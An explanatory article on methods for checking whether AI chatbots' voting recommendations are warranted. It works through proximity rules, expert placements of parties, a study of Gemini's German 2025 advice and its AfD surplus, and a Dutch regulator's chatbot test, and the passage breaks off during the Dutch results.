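# How to tell whether an AI's party recommendation is warranted

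## What a warranted party recommendation would be

A party recommendation is an answer to a voter who asks which party to vote for. Voters have long been able to get one from a voting advice application (VAA), an online questionnaire that compares a user's answers on policy questions with the parties' positions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini now give recommendations too, and researchers and regulators have called some of these recommendations biased. This criticism assumes that the chatbot should have named a different party, given what the voter said. Political scientists have several methods for working out which party that is, and the methods do not always give the same result.

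Suppose a German voter tells a chatbot that they would pay higher taxes for better social services, want less immigration, and put economic growth ahead of climate policy. The voter adds how much each issue matters to them, and the chatbot replies with the name of one party. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) ran this exchange with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, using the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. Each view was given as a number from 1 to 11, with an importance rating from 1 to 5. The prompt allowed Gemini to name only one party per voter, without comment.

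Several judgements go into that one name, and two fair-minded people could disagree about any of them.

### The judgements behind one name

The most obvious judgement is where the parties stand. Somebody has to estimate a party's position on taxes as a point on a scale, because its programme, leadership, voting record and internal factions may conflict.

Somebody must also decide which issues count. Atkinson and Saproza's test used taxes, immigration and climate because those were the issues on which the survey had recorded both a view and its importance. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf describes a longer process for Wahl-O-Mat, the VAA of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). A group of young people drafts around 100 statements with the help of experts, and the team cuts them to about 80. The parties answer, a statistical check removes statements on which they differ too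 little, and 38 remain. An issue on which nearly all parties agree therefore drops out, even for a user who cares about little else. Democratic Audit's *When using Voter Advice Applications citizens should be aware* raises the general problem that whoever picks the issues is deciding what is at stake in the election.

A chatbot lets voters raise their own issues, which Atkinson and Saproza count among its advantages. But if the recommendation rests only on what the voter typed, every issue left out has a weight of zero, which is a strong assumption when the voter wrote only three sentences. The weights on the remaining issues are also rough. They represent salience, political scientists' term for how important an issue is to a voter or party, as distinct from the side taken. On a five-point scale, an issue rated 5 counts five times as much as an issue rated 1, though few people who tick "very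 important" mean anything that exact.

A party can also suit a voter for reasons besides policy. In *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk (2008) calculated which candidate best fitted each voter's own values and priorities. Alongside policy views, they counted party loyalty, closeness to social groups, the candidates' character and the sitting president's performance. They also accepted that a voter may reasonably pass over a favourite who has little chance of winning to keep out someone worse. An AI can't learn about these other considerations from a voter's views on three policies.

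Political theorists disagree about whether it should matter. Anderson and Fossen (2014), in *Voting Advice Applications and Political Theory*, call the usual VAA design the "matching model" and argue that it commits its makers to a norm of issue voting, under which competent voters find the party whose policy stands fit their own. Deliberative democrats object that people's existing preferences carry no automatic authority, because politics is supposed to reshape them through argument with others. Agonists, who stress that citizens can always contest existing democratic arrangements, worry that voters too readily accept the issues and parties presented to them. *What's the Point of Voting Advice Applications?* (2014) links the matching model to the social choice conception of democracy, broadly the view that an election adds up individual preferences.

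These objections are serious when matching is treated as an account of good citizenship, but weaker when it is used to check a chatbot's recommendation. A voter who supplies policy views and asks for a party is asking which party fits those views. A checker who replaced them with better-considered views would be grading the answer to a different question. If the voter had asked which party governs most competently, a policy match would be the wrong test.

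The last judgement is which formula to use to combine the positions, issues and weights. Lau and colleagues tried four formulas, which weighted the considerations equally or by importance and then summed or averaged them. In most years, the choice of formula barely changed the estimated share of voters who had chosen their best candidate. But the averaging formulas picked third-party candidates noticeably more often, which suggests that the formula matters more when there are more than two options.

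A recommendation is warranted when the party it names is the voter's best match under a stated yardstick and a stated matching rule. The yardstick is the source of the party positions, and the matching rule is the formula that picks the best match from those positions and the voter's views. If either one changes, the same recommendation to the same voter may no longer be warranted.

### The proximity rule, with numbers

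The commonest matching rule is a proximity rule, which picks the party at the smallest total distance from the voter. Atkinson and Saproza use a version that weights each issue by its importance:

**Congruence with party j = − Σᵢ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|**

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is party j's position on it, and wᵢ is the importance the voter gives it. The vertical bars mean the size of the gap between the two positions, whichever side the party is on. The formula multiplies each gap by the issue's importance, adds these up over all issues, and puts a minus sign in front. Congruence, the closeness of a party's positions to the voter's, is therefore zero when the two agree on everything and falls further below zero as they disagree more. The rule selects the party with the highest congruence.

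This example uses one voter, three parties and two issues, and all the numbers are invented. On taxes, 1 means more services and higher taxes, and 11 means fewer services and lower taxes. On immigration, 1 means making it easier and 11 means restricting it.

| | Taxes (importance 5) | Immigration (importance 3) | Weighted distance | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 4 | 8 | | |
| Party A | 3 | 4 | 5×1 + 3×4 = 17 | −17 |
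| Party B | 6 | 6 | 5×2 + 3×2 = 16 | −16 |
| Party C | 9 | 10 | 5×5 + 3×2 = 31 | −31 |

Party B wins by one point. Party A is very close to the voter on taxes but far away on immigration, while Party B is moderately close on both.

If a different group of experts puts Party B at 6.4 on taxes instead of 6, its distance becomes 5×2.4 + 3×2 = 18 and Party A wins with 17, even though neither the voter's views nor Party B's policy has changed. A small change in the weights has the same effect. If the voter rates immigration 2 instead of 3, Party A's distance falls to 13 and Party B's only to 14. Party C would need a tax position below 6 to overtake Party B. That is more than three points from its current position, and experts would not plausibly disagree by that much.

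The defensible set contains every party that could be the voter's best match under a given yardstick and matching rule. To find it, a checker has to state how precise the yardstick is. Suppose every party position in the table could be off by half a point in either direction. Party A's distance then lies between 13 and 21, Party B's between 12 and 20, and Party C's between 27 and 35. Either A or B could be the closest party, but C could not, so the defensible set is A and B. It would be reasonable to call a chatbot mistaken for naming Party C to this voter, but odd to call it mistaken for naming Party A. The set is larger when the yardstick is coarser or the parties stand closer together.

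Working VAAs can produce results nearly as close. Wahl-O-Mat uses a simple proximity rule, set out in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), with three possible answers to each statement (agree, neutral and disagree). A party gets two points for giving the same answer as the user, one if only one of them is neutral, and none if they are opposed. Points are doubled on statements that the user marks as important. In the agency's sample calculation, the user skips two of the 38 statements and doubles seven, which makes 86 points available. The best party gets 54 points (62.8 per cent) and the runner-up 49 (57.0 per cent). If the leading party had given the opposite answer on one doubled statement and one ordinary statement where it agreed with the user, it would have lost six points and fallen behind the runner-up.

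Wahl-O-Mat shows users how closely they match each party they chose to compare. It ranks the parties, with a bar for each, and users can open any statement to see where they disagreed. According to *Bundestag election* (2025), a guide to the tool for that year's vote, the bpb stresses that Wahl-O-Mat is a source of information and does not advise anyone how to vote. If a chatbot names only one party, the user cannot tell whether the runner-up was one point behind or fifteen.

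### Where party positions come from

Every z in the formula is somebody's estimate, and researchers and toolmakers get these estimates in five main ways.

In an expert survey, political scientists place each party on numbered scales and the organisers average the answers. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) is the main European one, and Atkinson and Saproza took their party positions from its 2024 round. *Measuring Issue Congruence in Western Europe* (Gatti, 2026) notes that the errors are largest for new, small and non-governing parties, and that an average can be based on a few experts who sharply disagree.

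VAAs ask parties and voters to respond to the same statements, in the same words and on the same scale. Some combine the parties' own answers with experts' reading of party documents. *Voting Advice Applications* (Garzia, Marschall and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 countries have had at least one VAA, and that the Dutch StemWijzer grew from 6,500 users in 1998 to over 9 million in 2023.

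Others rely on self-placement alone, where the party itself states its position. Wahl-O-Mat's answers, for example, come exclusively from the parties (bpb, 2025). A party knows best what it stands for, but it also has the strongest motive to slant its answers. *Keeping Promises* (Fivaz, Louwerse and Schwarz, 2014) reports that Dutch parties have openly admitted to answering VAA questionnaires strategically. Some Swiss parties give their candidates guidelines for the answers, although in one survey only a tenth of candidates had followed them to any considerable extent.

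In manifesto coding, coders assign each statement in a party's election programme to a policy category and calculate each category's share. The Manifesto Project does this for elections going back to before the Second World War. Anyone can check the coding against the programme, which is public. But the shares reflect how much a party writes about a subject as well as which side it takes, and the categories can be crude. Gatti gives the example of immigration, for which the Manifesto Project offers only positive and negative mentions of multiculturalism.

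Parliamentary votes show what parties did rather than what they promised. heise online's *Bundestag election* describes two German tools for the 2025 election, DeinWal and Real-O-Mat, which match users to parties based on Bundestag decisions from the previous term. Parties without seats have no such record, and those with seats often vote as members of the government or the opposition, whatever they think of the proposal. *Government‐opposition or left‐right?*, a study of 16 legislatures, found that government-opposition interests drove voting more than the parties' policy positions did.

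The sources do not fully agree. *Estimating party policy positions* compared expert placements on the left–right scale with coded manifestos and found some agreement but many inconsistencies. Ecker et al. (2021), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos*, added surveys of party elites. On left and right, the elites and the experts agreed more with each other than with the manifestos, which placed parties closer to the centre. On the European Union, no source was clearly more valid than the rest. Gatti thinks no objective benchmark is free of drawbacks. Recommendations are still worth checking, but a party outside the defensible set on one measure may be inside it on another, so an accusation of error is much stronger when the party is outside on several.

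### Wrong, tilted or merely uneven

People who call a chatbot's voting advice biased may mean quite different things, and each needs its own evidence.

They may mean that it gave somebody the wrong party. If the voter in the table gets Party C, that one case is enough to show that the recommendation is unwarranted on that yardstick and rule. It isn't enough to show bias, because a chatbot's output varies between attempts and the next voter's error may favour a different party.

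People who call a chatbot biased may mean that it leans towards a party across many voters. To show this, a checker needs to compare how often the chatbot and the matching rule name each party for the same large group of voters. If 1,000 voters ask, and the rule puts Party A first for 200 of them but the chatbot names Party A to 300, the chatbot leans towards Party A, provided that the rule is reliable on Party A's positions.

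The number of wrong answers a chatbot gives doesn't show whether it tilts toward one party. If it wrongly sends 50 of Party B's best matches to Party A and 50 of Party A's to Party B, it has made 100 errors with no tilt. A tilt without errors is harder to spot. If the chatbot names Party A for 100 voters like the one in the table, for whom A and B are both defensible, no single voter has grounds for complaint, yet every close call has gone to Party A. A test that only counts answers outside the defensible set would miss this, so a checker also has to look at how the close calls are divided between the parties.

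Or people may mean only that the totals are lopsided, with the chatbot naming one party to 45 per cent of those who asked and another to 5 per cent. This is not by itself evidence of bias, because it may only reflect who asked. Gatti notes that users of euandi, a Europe-wide VAA, are disproportionately young, male, highly educated and interested in politics. Even a perfect matching tool would give such a group a different mix of parties than it would give the whole electorate.

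Artificial voters do not remove the problem. Suppose a researcher spreads invented voters evenly along a scale from 1 to 11, with parties at 3, 4 and 9. The proximity rule assigns each voter to the nearest party, so the boundaries fall at 3.5 and 6.5, and the parties get 25, 30 and 45 per cent of the voters. The party at 9 gets the most because it has no close neighbour, not because anyone has favoured it, and equal shares would be a sign of an error.

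### Why votes are not the standard

How people actually voted may not settle whether a party recommendation is warranted. If a chatbot is given the views of someone who voted for the Greens and names another party, the recommendation seems wrong, but it could still be warranted.

Lau and Redlawsk (1997), in *Voting Correctly*, gave the main reason to resist. They call a vote correct if it goes to the candidate the voter would have chosen with full information. They ran a mock election campaign, then showed participants everything about two of the candidates and asked whether they would stand by their vote. About two-thirds said they would. For real elections, Lau and colleagues had to calculate the correct choice from survey answers, using the judgements of the better-informed respondents to establish where the candidates stood. Over the nine American presidential elections from 1972 to 2004,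 about 75 per cent of voters chose correctly, ranging from under 51 per cent in 1980 to just over 85 per cent in 2004.

By those figures, an adviser that told all voters to vote as they actually did would recommend the wrong candidate to about a quarter of them. It would also be useless, since people ask for advice to choose better than they would alone.

In the original experiments, the calculation agreed with participants' fully informed choices only about 74 per cent of the time, so some of the votes it marks as incorrect were probably fine. People know things about their own reasons that a survey does not pick up. This is a good reason to be modest about advising voters with any matching rule, but the vote is still not a better test of a chatbot that received only policy views.

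According to Atkinson and Saproza, a gap between Gemini's advice and how Germans actually voted in 2025 might come from the design of their study. The Free Democrats (FDP) went into the election with a reputation damaged by their time in an unpopular coalition, and some people who agreed with the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) may have held back because of the stigma attached to it. A voter's views on taxes, immigration and climate don't capture either influence. Atkinson and Saproza therefore consider it fairer to compare Gemini with a proximity rule that uses the same three views and importance ratings.

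A vote also doesn't show how close the decision was. Users of euandi rate how likely they are to vote for each party, and some give the same top score to two or more. Their vote records only one of these parties, so a checker who treated it as the only right answer would count recommending any of the others as a mistake.

The national result is an even weaker standard. It adds up the choices of millions of people who never asked the chatbot anything, including those who voted out of habit, for a local candidate's party, or to keep someone else out. A chatbot could match it by naming parties at random in proportion to their vote share, without reading anything voters wrote.

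## Germany 2025: Gemini's advice checked against expert placements

Atkinson and Saproza concluded that Gemini's advice to German voters was biased because it differed in a consistent direction from the advice of a proximity rule. That rule needed 21 party positions, for seven parties on three issues. All of them came from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), so the comparison can't be more precise than the survey's placements.

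### How the survey places a party

*The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest CHES round, in which 609 specialists rated 279 parties in 31 countries. The experts on Germany answered between 10 October and 20 November 2024, at least three months before the election of 23 February 2025. They rated the position of each party's leadership, which may differ from that of its members.

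The policy scales run from 0 to 10, and only the two ends have labels, so each expert has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. *2019 Chapel Hill Expert Survey* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2020) gives the wording of the previous round. On taxes, 0 meant that a party strongly favoured improving public services and 10 that it strongly favoured reducing taxes. On immigration, 0 meant a liberal policy and 10 a restrictive one. On the environment, 0 meant putting environmental protection ahead of economic growth and 10 meant the reverse.

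The average doesn't show how much the experts disagree. A party that ten experts place at 7 gets the same score as one that five place at 4 and five at 10, even though no expert placed the second party at 7. CHES also publishes the individual answers so that researchers can calculate the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical expert is from the average.

The number of experts behind each average varies. The 2024 round had about 20 per country. For Germany, the 2017 Chapel Hill Expert Survey drew on 14 experts, and 29 rated the Christian Democrats (CDU) in 2019. More answers make an average more reliable, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. Suppose, for illustration, that the experts' answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The average of 20 answers then has a standard error of 1.5/√20, or 0.34, which gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.7 points either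 side of the average. With 14 experts, the range is about 0.8 points either side.

Gatti's warning that errors are largest for new, small and non-governing parties matters a lot in Germany. Experts have less evidence for placing such parties, which have a short record or have never had to choose between their promises in office. Fewer experts also follow them. Jankowski, Kurella and colleagues (2022) ran a separate survey of political scientists before the 2021 election, described in *Die Positionen der Parteien zur Bundestagswahl 2021* ("The parties' positions at the 2021 federal election"). Respondents could skip any party, and they placed the small Free Voters far less often than the others.

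The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW) was new, small and outside the federal government. Former politicians of the far-left party Die Linke founded it in January 2024, so the CHES experts rated it in its first year, before it had fought a federal election. It also combines left-wing economics with right-wing cultural positions, a mixture that Steiner and Hillen call unusual in *Who Votes for the Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht (BSW)?* An expert therefore can't infer the party's position on immigration from its position on taxes.

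The experts' own politics seem to have affected their placements only slightly. Nearly all of the 361 who answered Jankowski and colleagues put themselves as far as possible from the far-right AfD, and on the whole they felt closest to the Greens and the Social Democrats (SPD). Professors put the Greens, the SPD and the CDU further left than doctoral students did, but by at most one point on a 20-point scale, or about half a point on the CHES scale. This difference nearly disappeared once Jankowski and colleagues accounted for how close each expert felt to the party.

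That is reassuring about most parties but less so about the AfD. Detecting the effect of sympathy requires comparing experts who like a party with experts who don't, and hardly any of these experts liked the AfD. If almost all of them rated it as slightly too extreme, the comparison would not reveal the error.

CHES is still a reasonable benchmark. Rovny and colleagues note that researchers who use language models to estimate party positions continue to validate their results against it. But its positions have a margin of error, and Atkinson and Saproza treat them as exact in their calculation.

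### What Gemini recommended

The voters came from the German Longitudinal Election Study (GLES), an academic survey that questioned 7,337 people after the election. Atkinson and Saproza kept the 6,022 who said they had voted. They uploaded the answers to Gemini 3 Flash in files of 20 people each and asked it to fill in the last column with the party each person should give their second vote, the one Germans cast for a party.

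There were seven options under the proximity rule, with the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, counted as one. The CDU/CSU, the FDP and the AfD were on the right, and the SPD, the Greens and Die Linke were on the left. Atkinson and Saproza treat the BSW as ambiguous. The CDU/CSU won the election with 28.5 per cent (Neu and Pokorny, 2025, *Bundestagswahl in Deutschland am 23. Februar 2025*).

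Gemini named the same party as the rule for just under 70 per cent of voters. It recommended the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens about as often as respondents had voted for them. The large differences were for parties at the edges of the political spectrum. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29 per cent of the sample, against 19 or 20 per cent under the rule (the paper gives both figures). It recommended Die Linke to under 2 per cent, against 5 per cent under the rule, and almost never named the BSW.

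The AfD's surplus is between 540 and 600 voters. Gemini's recommendation differed from the rule's for roughly 1,900 voters, so most of the differences either cancelled out or didn't involve the AfD.

Just under 15 per cent of the sample reported voting for the AfD, so Gemini recommended the party almost twice as often as people said they had voted for it. But the AfD won 20.8 per cent in the election, so the sample contained too few AfD voters or some of them did not say so. The comparison with the rule is stronger because it avoids this problem.

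When Gemini departed from the rule, it usually recommended a party in the same ideological bloc. Its additional AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the rule matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and it recommended the SPD to most of the people it moved away from Die Linke. The one sizeable shift across the political centre was from the SPD to the CDU/CSU. Gemini also recommended the AfD to a sizeable share of the few people whom the rule matched with the BSW.

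Some of these errors are more serious than "within a bloc" suggests. Recommending the AfD to a CDU/CSU voter is a much bigger error than recommending the Greens to an SPD voter, because the CDU/CSU refuses to govern with the AfD, and many of its voters regard that divide as the most important one in German politics.

Atkinson and Saproza also ran the whole exercise a second time. Gemini gave 85 per cent of voters the same party as before and matched the rule for 67 per cent. The totals for each party were almost identical to those in the first run. Chance therefore has a real effect on the advice an individual gets, since about one voter in seven was given a different party the second time. But it can't explain the AfD's surplus, which was the same size in both runs.

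### Congruence gained and missed

Counting matches says nothing about how bad a mismatch is, so Atkinson and Saproza use two further measures, both built on the congruence score:

**Congruence gained = congruence with Gemini's party − congruence with the party voted for**

**Congruence missed = highest available congruence − congruence with Gemini's party**

The invented voter in the previous section scored −17 with Party A, −16 with Party B and −31 with Party C. If that voter had chosen C and Gemini recommended A, the congruence gained would be 14 and the congruence missed 1. In a simple count, Gemini's answer would be a failure to match the rule, even though A scored far better than C and almost as well as B.

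Just over half of the voters would have gained congruence by following Gemini's advice, and just over 12 per cent would have lost it. For just over a third, Gemini named the party they had voted for, so their congruence would have stayed the same. The average gain was 7.84, equivalent to being about a point and a half closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. For 32 per cent of voters, another party would have scored higher than the one Gemini named.

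The gains are less impressive than they look, because an adviser that considers only the three scored issues has a large built-in advantage over voters' own choices. The proximity rule, which picks the closest party on those issues, could never produce a loss. The 12 per cent of voters who would have lost by following Gemini are more informative, because Gemini was given their views and still recommended a party further from them than the one they voted for.

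People who voted for Die Linke or the BSW show the problem most clearly. Their estimated gains were 9.5 and 10 points higher than those of CDU/CSU voters, after Atkinson and Saproza controlled for age, education and other characteristics. But the three issues did not include cooperation with the AfD, which Die Linke won support late in the campaign by opposing, or arms deliveries to Ukraine, which the BSW campaigned against. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2025), a foundation close to the CDU, found that voters influenced by the campaign cited trust in politicians and possible coalitions as well as party positions. Someone who voted for the BSW because of its position on Ukraine may lose that position by switching to the SPD, even if their estimated gain is ten points.

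The most encouraging result is that people with little interest in politics or little education were predicted to gain the most from Gemini's advice. The predicted gain was 43 per cent higher for those with the lowest interest in politics than for those with the highest, and 32 per cent higher for the least educated than for the most educated. Congruence missed hardly varied with interest or education, so the advice was about equally accurate for everyone. The less interested had more to gain because their votes had been further from their views. In the experiment, though, a survey had turned these voters' opinions into numbers. Atkinson and Saproza accept that real users are unlikely to express themselves that way, and that earlier conversations may affect the answers they get.

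### Why the AfD came out ahead

Atkinson and Saproza call the AfD's surplus a bias but admit they don't know its source. They show that Gemini leans towards the AfD relative to one benchmark and under one matching rule. Whether that lean is a fault in Gemini depends on its cause, and several of the possible causes would imply little fault.

One possible explanation, also raised in the paper, is that Gemini places the CDU/CSU further from the AfD on immigration than the experts do. Suppose the experts put the CDU/CSU at 8.5 on the voters' 11-point scale and the AfD at 10.5. On that issue alone, the boundary between the parties is halfway, at 9.5, and voters who answered 10 or 11 are matched with the AfD. If Gemini puts the CDU/CSU at 7, the boundary falls to 8.75, and voters who answered 9 are matched with the AfD as well. Because people answer in whole numbers, a small difference in one party's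 position can change the match for everyone who gave the same answer.

Many Germans are probably close to that boundary. Dallinger (2025) traced answers to the same three GLES questions from 2009 to 2023 and found growing support for limiting immigration and strong polarisation on the issue. Respondents tended towards the middle on taxes and social spending.

This explanation also fits the flow from the SPD to the CDU/CSU. If Gemini considered the CDU/CSU more moderate, the alliance would lose voters to the AfD and win them from the SPD, and its total might barely change, which is close to what happened.

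If Gemini does represent the CDU/CSU that way, it is probably out of date. Much of the text about the party was written while Angela Merkel led it. The party's 2025 manifesto called for "strict" limits on migration and an immediate de facto halt to admissions, according to Grundrechtekomitee (2025), a civil rights group that opposes both. In January 2025, after the CHES experts had answered, the CDU/CSU put migration proposals to the Bundestag and accepted AfD votes for them. Experts questioned in February might have placed it nearer the AfD. The rule would then have matched fewer voters with the AfD, and the gap with Gemini would have been wider.

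CHES listed the CSU separately from the CDU in 2019, and the experts surveyed by Jankowski and colleagues put it clearly to the CDU's right on the general left–right scale. A benchmark that uses the CDU's position for the whole alliance may therefore place the alliance slightly too far from the AfD, in which case the true gap would again be larger.

More broadly, Gemini may read the whole scale differently from the experts, which would explain more of the results. In an invented example, four parties compete on one scale from 1 to 11, voters are spread evenly along it, and an adviser places every party 0.6 points further left than the experts do.

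| | Experts' position | Share of voters | Adviser's position | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party on the left edge | 2 | 25% | 1.4 | 19% |
| Centre-left party | 5 | 30% | 4.4 | 30% |
| Centre-right party | 8 | 25% | 7.4 | 25% |
| Party on the right edge | 10 | 20% | 9.4 | 26% |

The party on the right edge gains six points and the one on the left edge loses six. The two in the middle keep their shares because they gain as many voters from the party on their left as they lose to the party on their right. Germany's results follow much the same pattern, with Die Linke losing voters to the SPD, the SPD to the CDU/CSU and the CDU/CSU to the AfD. Real parties do not fall along a single line on three issues, so this explanation is only a possibility, but it would produce a large AfD surplus without any special treatment of the AfD.

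The experts' reading of the scale may not be the right one either. Atkinson and Saproza added one point to the CHES scores so that they ran from 1 to 11 like the voters' answers, but the same number may still mean different things to experts and voters. A specialist who gives a party 8 on immigration has the full range of European parties in mind, while a voter who answers 8 may be thinking of neighbours and colleagues. The questions also differ slightly. The 2019 CHES item set lower taxes against "public services", which include schools and transport, whereas GLES asked about social services.

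The tax question needs a more basic check. In the original survey, high numbers meant more services and higher taxes. Atkinson and Saproza reversed the scale, telling Gemini in their prompt that high numbers mean lower taxes. Unless they also reversed the answers in the uploaded files, Gemini read every voter's view on taxes backwards. Agreement of nearly 70 per cent makes this mistake unlikely, and checking the files would show whether they made it.

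The move from the BSW to the AfD is harder to explain by where Gemini places the CDU/CSU. These voters presumably wanted generous public services and less immigration. Rovny and colleagues describe the AfD as decisively more right-wing on economics than older radical right parties such as France's National Rally, so it should be a poor match for these voters on taxes. Gemini may have given immigration more weight than the voters did, or treated a restrictive answer as a sign of an AfD supporter. Either would mean it was using a different matching rule. Atkinson and Saproza also mention directional voting, in which voters prefer parties that take strong positions on their side of an issue, but that should have helped Die Linke as well as the AfD.

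Gemini may also have left out the BSW because the prompt did not list the parties and it had to generate the names itself. The rule compared all seven parties for every voter. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD appears more often in Gemini's training data than Die Linke or the BSW. This is plausible for the BSW, which was founded in 2024, but less convincing for Die Linke, which has been in German politics under that name since 2007. Atkinson and Saproza cite earlier work in which ChatGPT 3.5 overestimated Die Linke's support when predicting votes in the 2017 election.

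Batching is another possible cause. Gemini had to return a complete table for 20 people without comment, which could encourage shortcuts such as recommending the AfD to everyone above a certain number on immigration. The other people in the same file may also have influenced an answer. The second run doesn't rule out a batching effect, because Gemini would produce the same totals if it took the same shortcut both times.

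It is also unclear whether the files included each respondent's vote. Atkinson and Saproza list the party each respondent voted for among the columns they kept before dividing up the data, but write elsewhere that Gemini received only views and priorities. If the votes were in the files, Gemini made little use of them, since it named the party the respondent had voted for only about a third of the time.

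The restriction to three issues is a good reason to doubt comparisons with actual votes, but it does less to explain the gap between Gemini and the rule, since both used the same three answers. It could help explain that gap only if Gemini guessed the voter's other views, for instance by assuming that someone who wants less immigration also agrees with the AfD on Europe or crime. A human adviser might make the same guess, but it would still depart from the task because the voter had said nothing about either subject.

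The remaining source of uncertainty is the experts' disagreement with each other. For a voter who gives all three issues the top importance of 5, the standard error of 0.34 from the earlier example means that each issue adds an uncertainty of 5 × 0.34 = 1.7 to a party's distance. If the errors are independent, the three issues together add 1.7 × √3 = 2.9, and the gap between two parties has an uncertainty of 2.9 × √2 = 4.1. The 95 per cent range is about eight points either side. For this voter, a party that trails the leader by less than eight points could easily be the true best match, so it belongs in the defensible set. The average gain from following Gemini is also about eight points.

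A large sample of voters doesn't reduce this uncertainty. If the experts' average for the CDU/CSU on immigration is half a point off, it is half a point off for all 6,022 people, so the errors don't cancel out and push the AfD's share under the rule in one direction. The true benchmark could be 16 or 24 per cent instead of 19 or 20. Nobody knows how wide that range is, because the calculation used only the experts' averages.

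### How to separate the explanations

A researcher could do part of the work without new answers from Gemini, by drawing a random set of experts with replacement, recomputing the 21 positions from their individual ratings and running the proximity rule again for every voter. Repeating this a thousand times would show how much the AfD's share depends on the choice of experts. The charge of bias would fail if the share often reached 29 per cent, but if it never passed 23 per cent, disagreement among the experts could not explain Gemini's answers. The researcher could also use the same calculation to find each voter's defensible set and count how many of Gemini's recommendations fall outside it.

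A second source of party placements would help with errors that all the CHES experts share. Kurz's *Who Represents Whom?* uses an Open Expert Survey of political scientists conducted for the 2025 election. The 2021 edition, run by Jankowski and colleagues, covered taxes, immigration and climate, so the new one may include party positions on the same issues. Placements by ordinary voters would be better still for the scale problem, since voters would place the parties and themselves on the same scale. GESIS's *GLES Tracking Oktober 2025, T62*, the questionnaire for a related survey, has three items on each of the issues. Two cover the respondent's own position and its importance, and the third may cover the parties' positions.

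The next step is to ask Gemini to place the seven parties on the three scales several times, and to run the proximity rule with its answers. If the rule then gives the AfD about 29 per cent, Gemini is matching voters correctly but from party positions that differ from the experts'. The disagreement would then be about where German parties stand, a subject on which language models have proved unreliable in other tests. If the AfD's share stays near 20 per cent, the difference must come from how Gemini matches voters to parties.

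The most informative test would hide the party names. A researcher would give Gemini the CHES positions with the parties labelled A to G, have it recommend one to each voter, and then repeat the run with the same positions and the real names. Any difference between the two runs, beyond the usual variation between attempts, would come from the names alone. Both runs should handle one voter at a time, to avoid the batching problem, and list all seven parties, so that Gemini doesn't leave out the BSW.

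Gemini is biased toward the AfD if it recommends the party to extra voters only when the party's name is visible. If the surplus disappears once Gemini is given the parties' positions, with or without their names, the more likely cause is poor information about the parties. A developer could reduce that problem by giving the model the current manifestos before it answers.

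## The Netherlands 2025: chatbots checked against voting aids

The German study calculated the best party for each voter using experts' placements and voters' importance ratings. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) instead started from a party, invented voters who shared its positions, and checked whether chatbots named that party. It took the positions from two well-known Dutch VAAs, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which place parties in different ways.

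### How the two voting aids place parties

StemWijzer is made by ProDemos, an organisation that teaches the public about democracy. According to ProDemos' *About the StemWijzer*, it began as a booklet with 60 quotations from election programmes and a scoring table. Users now respond to 30 statements with "agree", "disagree" or "no opinion". Parties determine their own positions by responding to the same statements, so they can answer strategically, as Dutch parties have admitted to doing.

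Kieskompas uses what political scientists call the iterative method. Its researchers first place each party on every statement, using the election programme and other public documents. The party answers the same statements separately. Where the answers differ, the researchers ask the party for an explanation or better evidence before they settle on a position. This lets a party correct a misreading but makes it hard to claim a position that its programme contradicts. If the programme doesn't mention an issue, the researchers have little evidence to check the party's answer against.

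The scales differ too. Kieskompas offers five answers, from "completely agree" to "completely disagree". A party that mildly favours a tax cut and a party that campaigns almost entirely on one would both "agree" on StemWijzer, but Kieskompas can place them a point apart.

The makers of each VAA also choose their own statements. Utrecht University notes in a leaflet for voters that the themes of the Dutch VAAs overlap only a little, which partly explains why one person can get different results from them. Makers generally look for statements that divide the parties. For the tests it ran in Belgium in 2024, the Flemish broadcaster VRT also required the policy to be within the powers of the level of government up for election, and most statements proposed a change to current policy. A statement on a less important subject could qualify if the parties' answers reflected a central political divide.

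The choice of statements can decide which party a VAA recommends. Suppose a voter agrees with Party X on 80 per cent of economic statements and 40 per cent of cultural ones, and with Party Y on 50 and 80 per cent. A VAA with 20 economic and 10 cultural statements gives X 20 agreements and Y 18. With 10 economic and 20 cultural statements, X gets 16 and Y gets 21. The voter and the parties hold the same positions in both cases, and both sets of statements would look reasonable to most people.

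### How the authority built its voters

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes the test design. The authority used statements from both VAAs to build profiles that each fitted one party's positions. It asked four chatbots to name a top three for each profile, and counted the advice as correct if it matched the party the profile was based on.

The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, report that the authority used 200 profiles for each party in parliament. Fifteen parties held seats, which would make 3,000 profiles, but Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. The figures would agree if 1,500 profiles came from each VAA, though that is only a guess.

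A VAA has one complete set of answers per party, so 200 different profiles can't all be exact copies of it. Some presumably omitted statements or differed from the party's answers in places, which affects how certain the right answer is.

### What the chatbots recommended

In over 56 per cent of cases, the party the chatbots put first was either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint list of the Greens and Labour, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). For one chatbot, the share was over 80 per cent. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) splits the overall figure into 30 per cent for the PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA.

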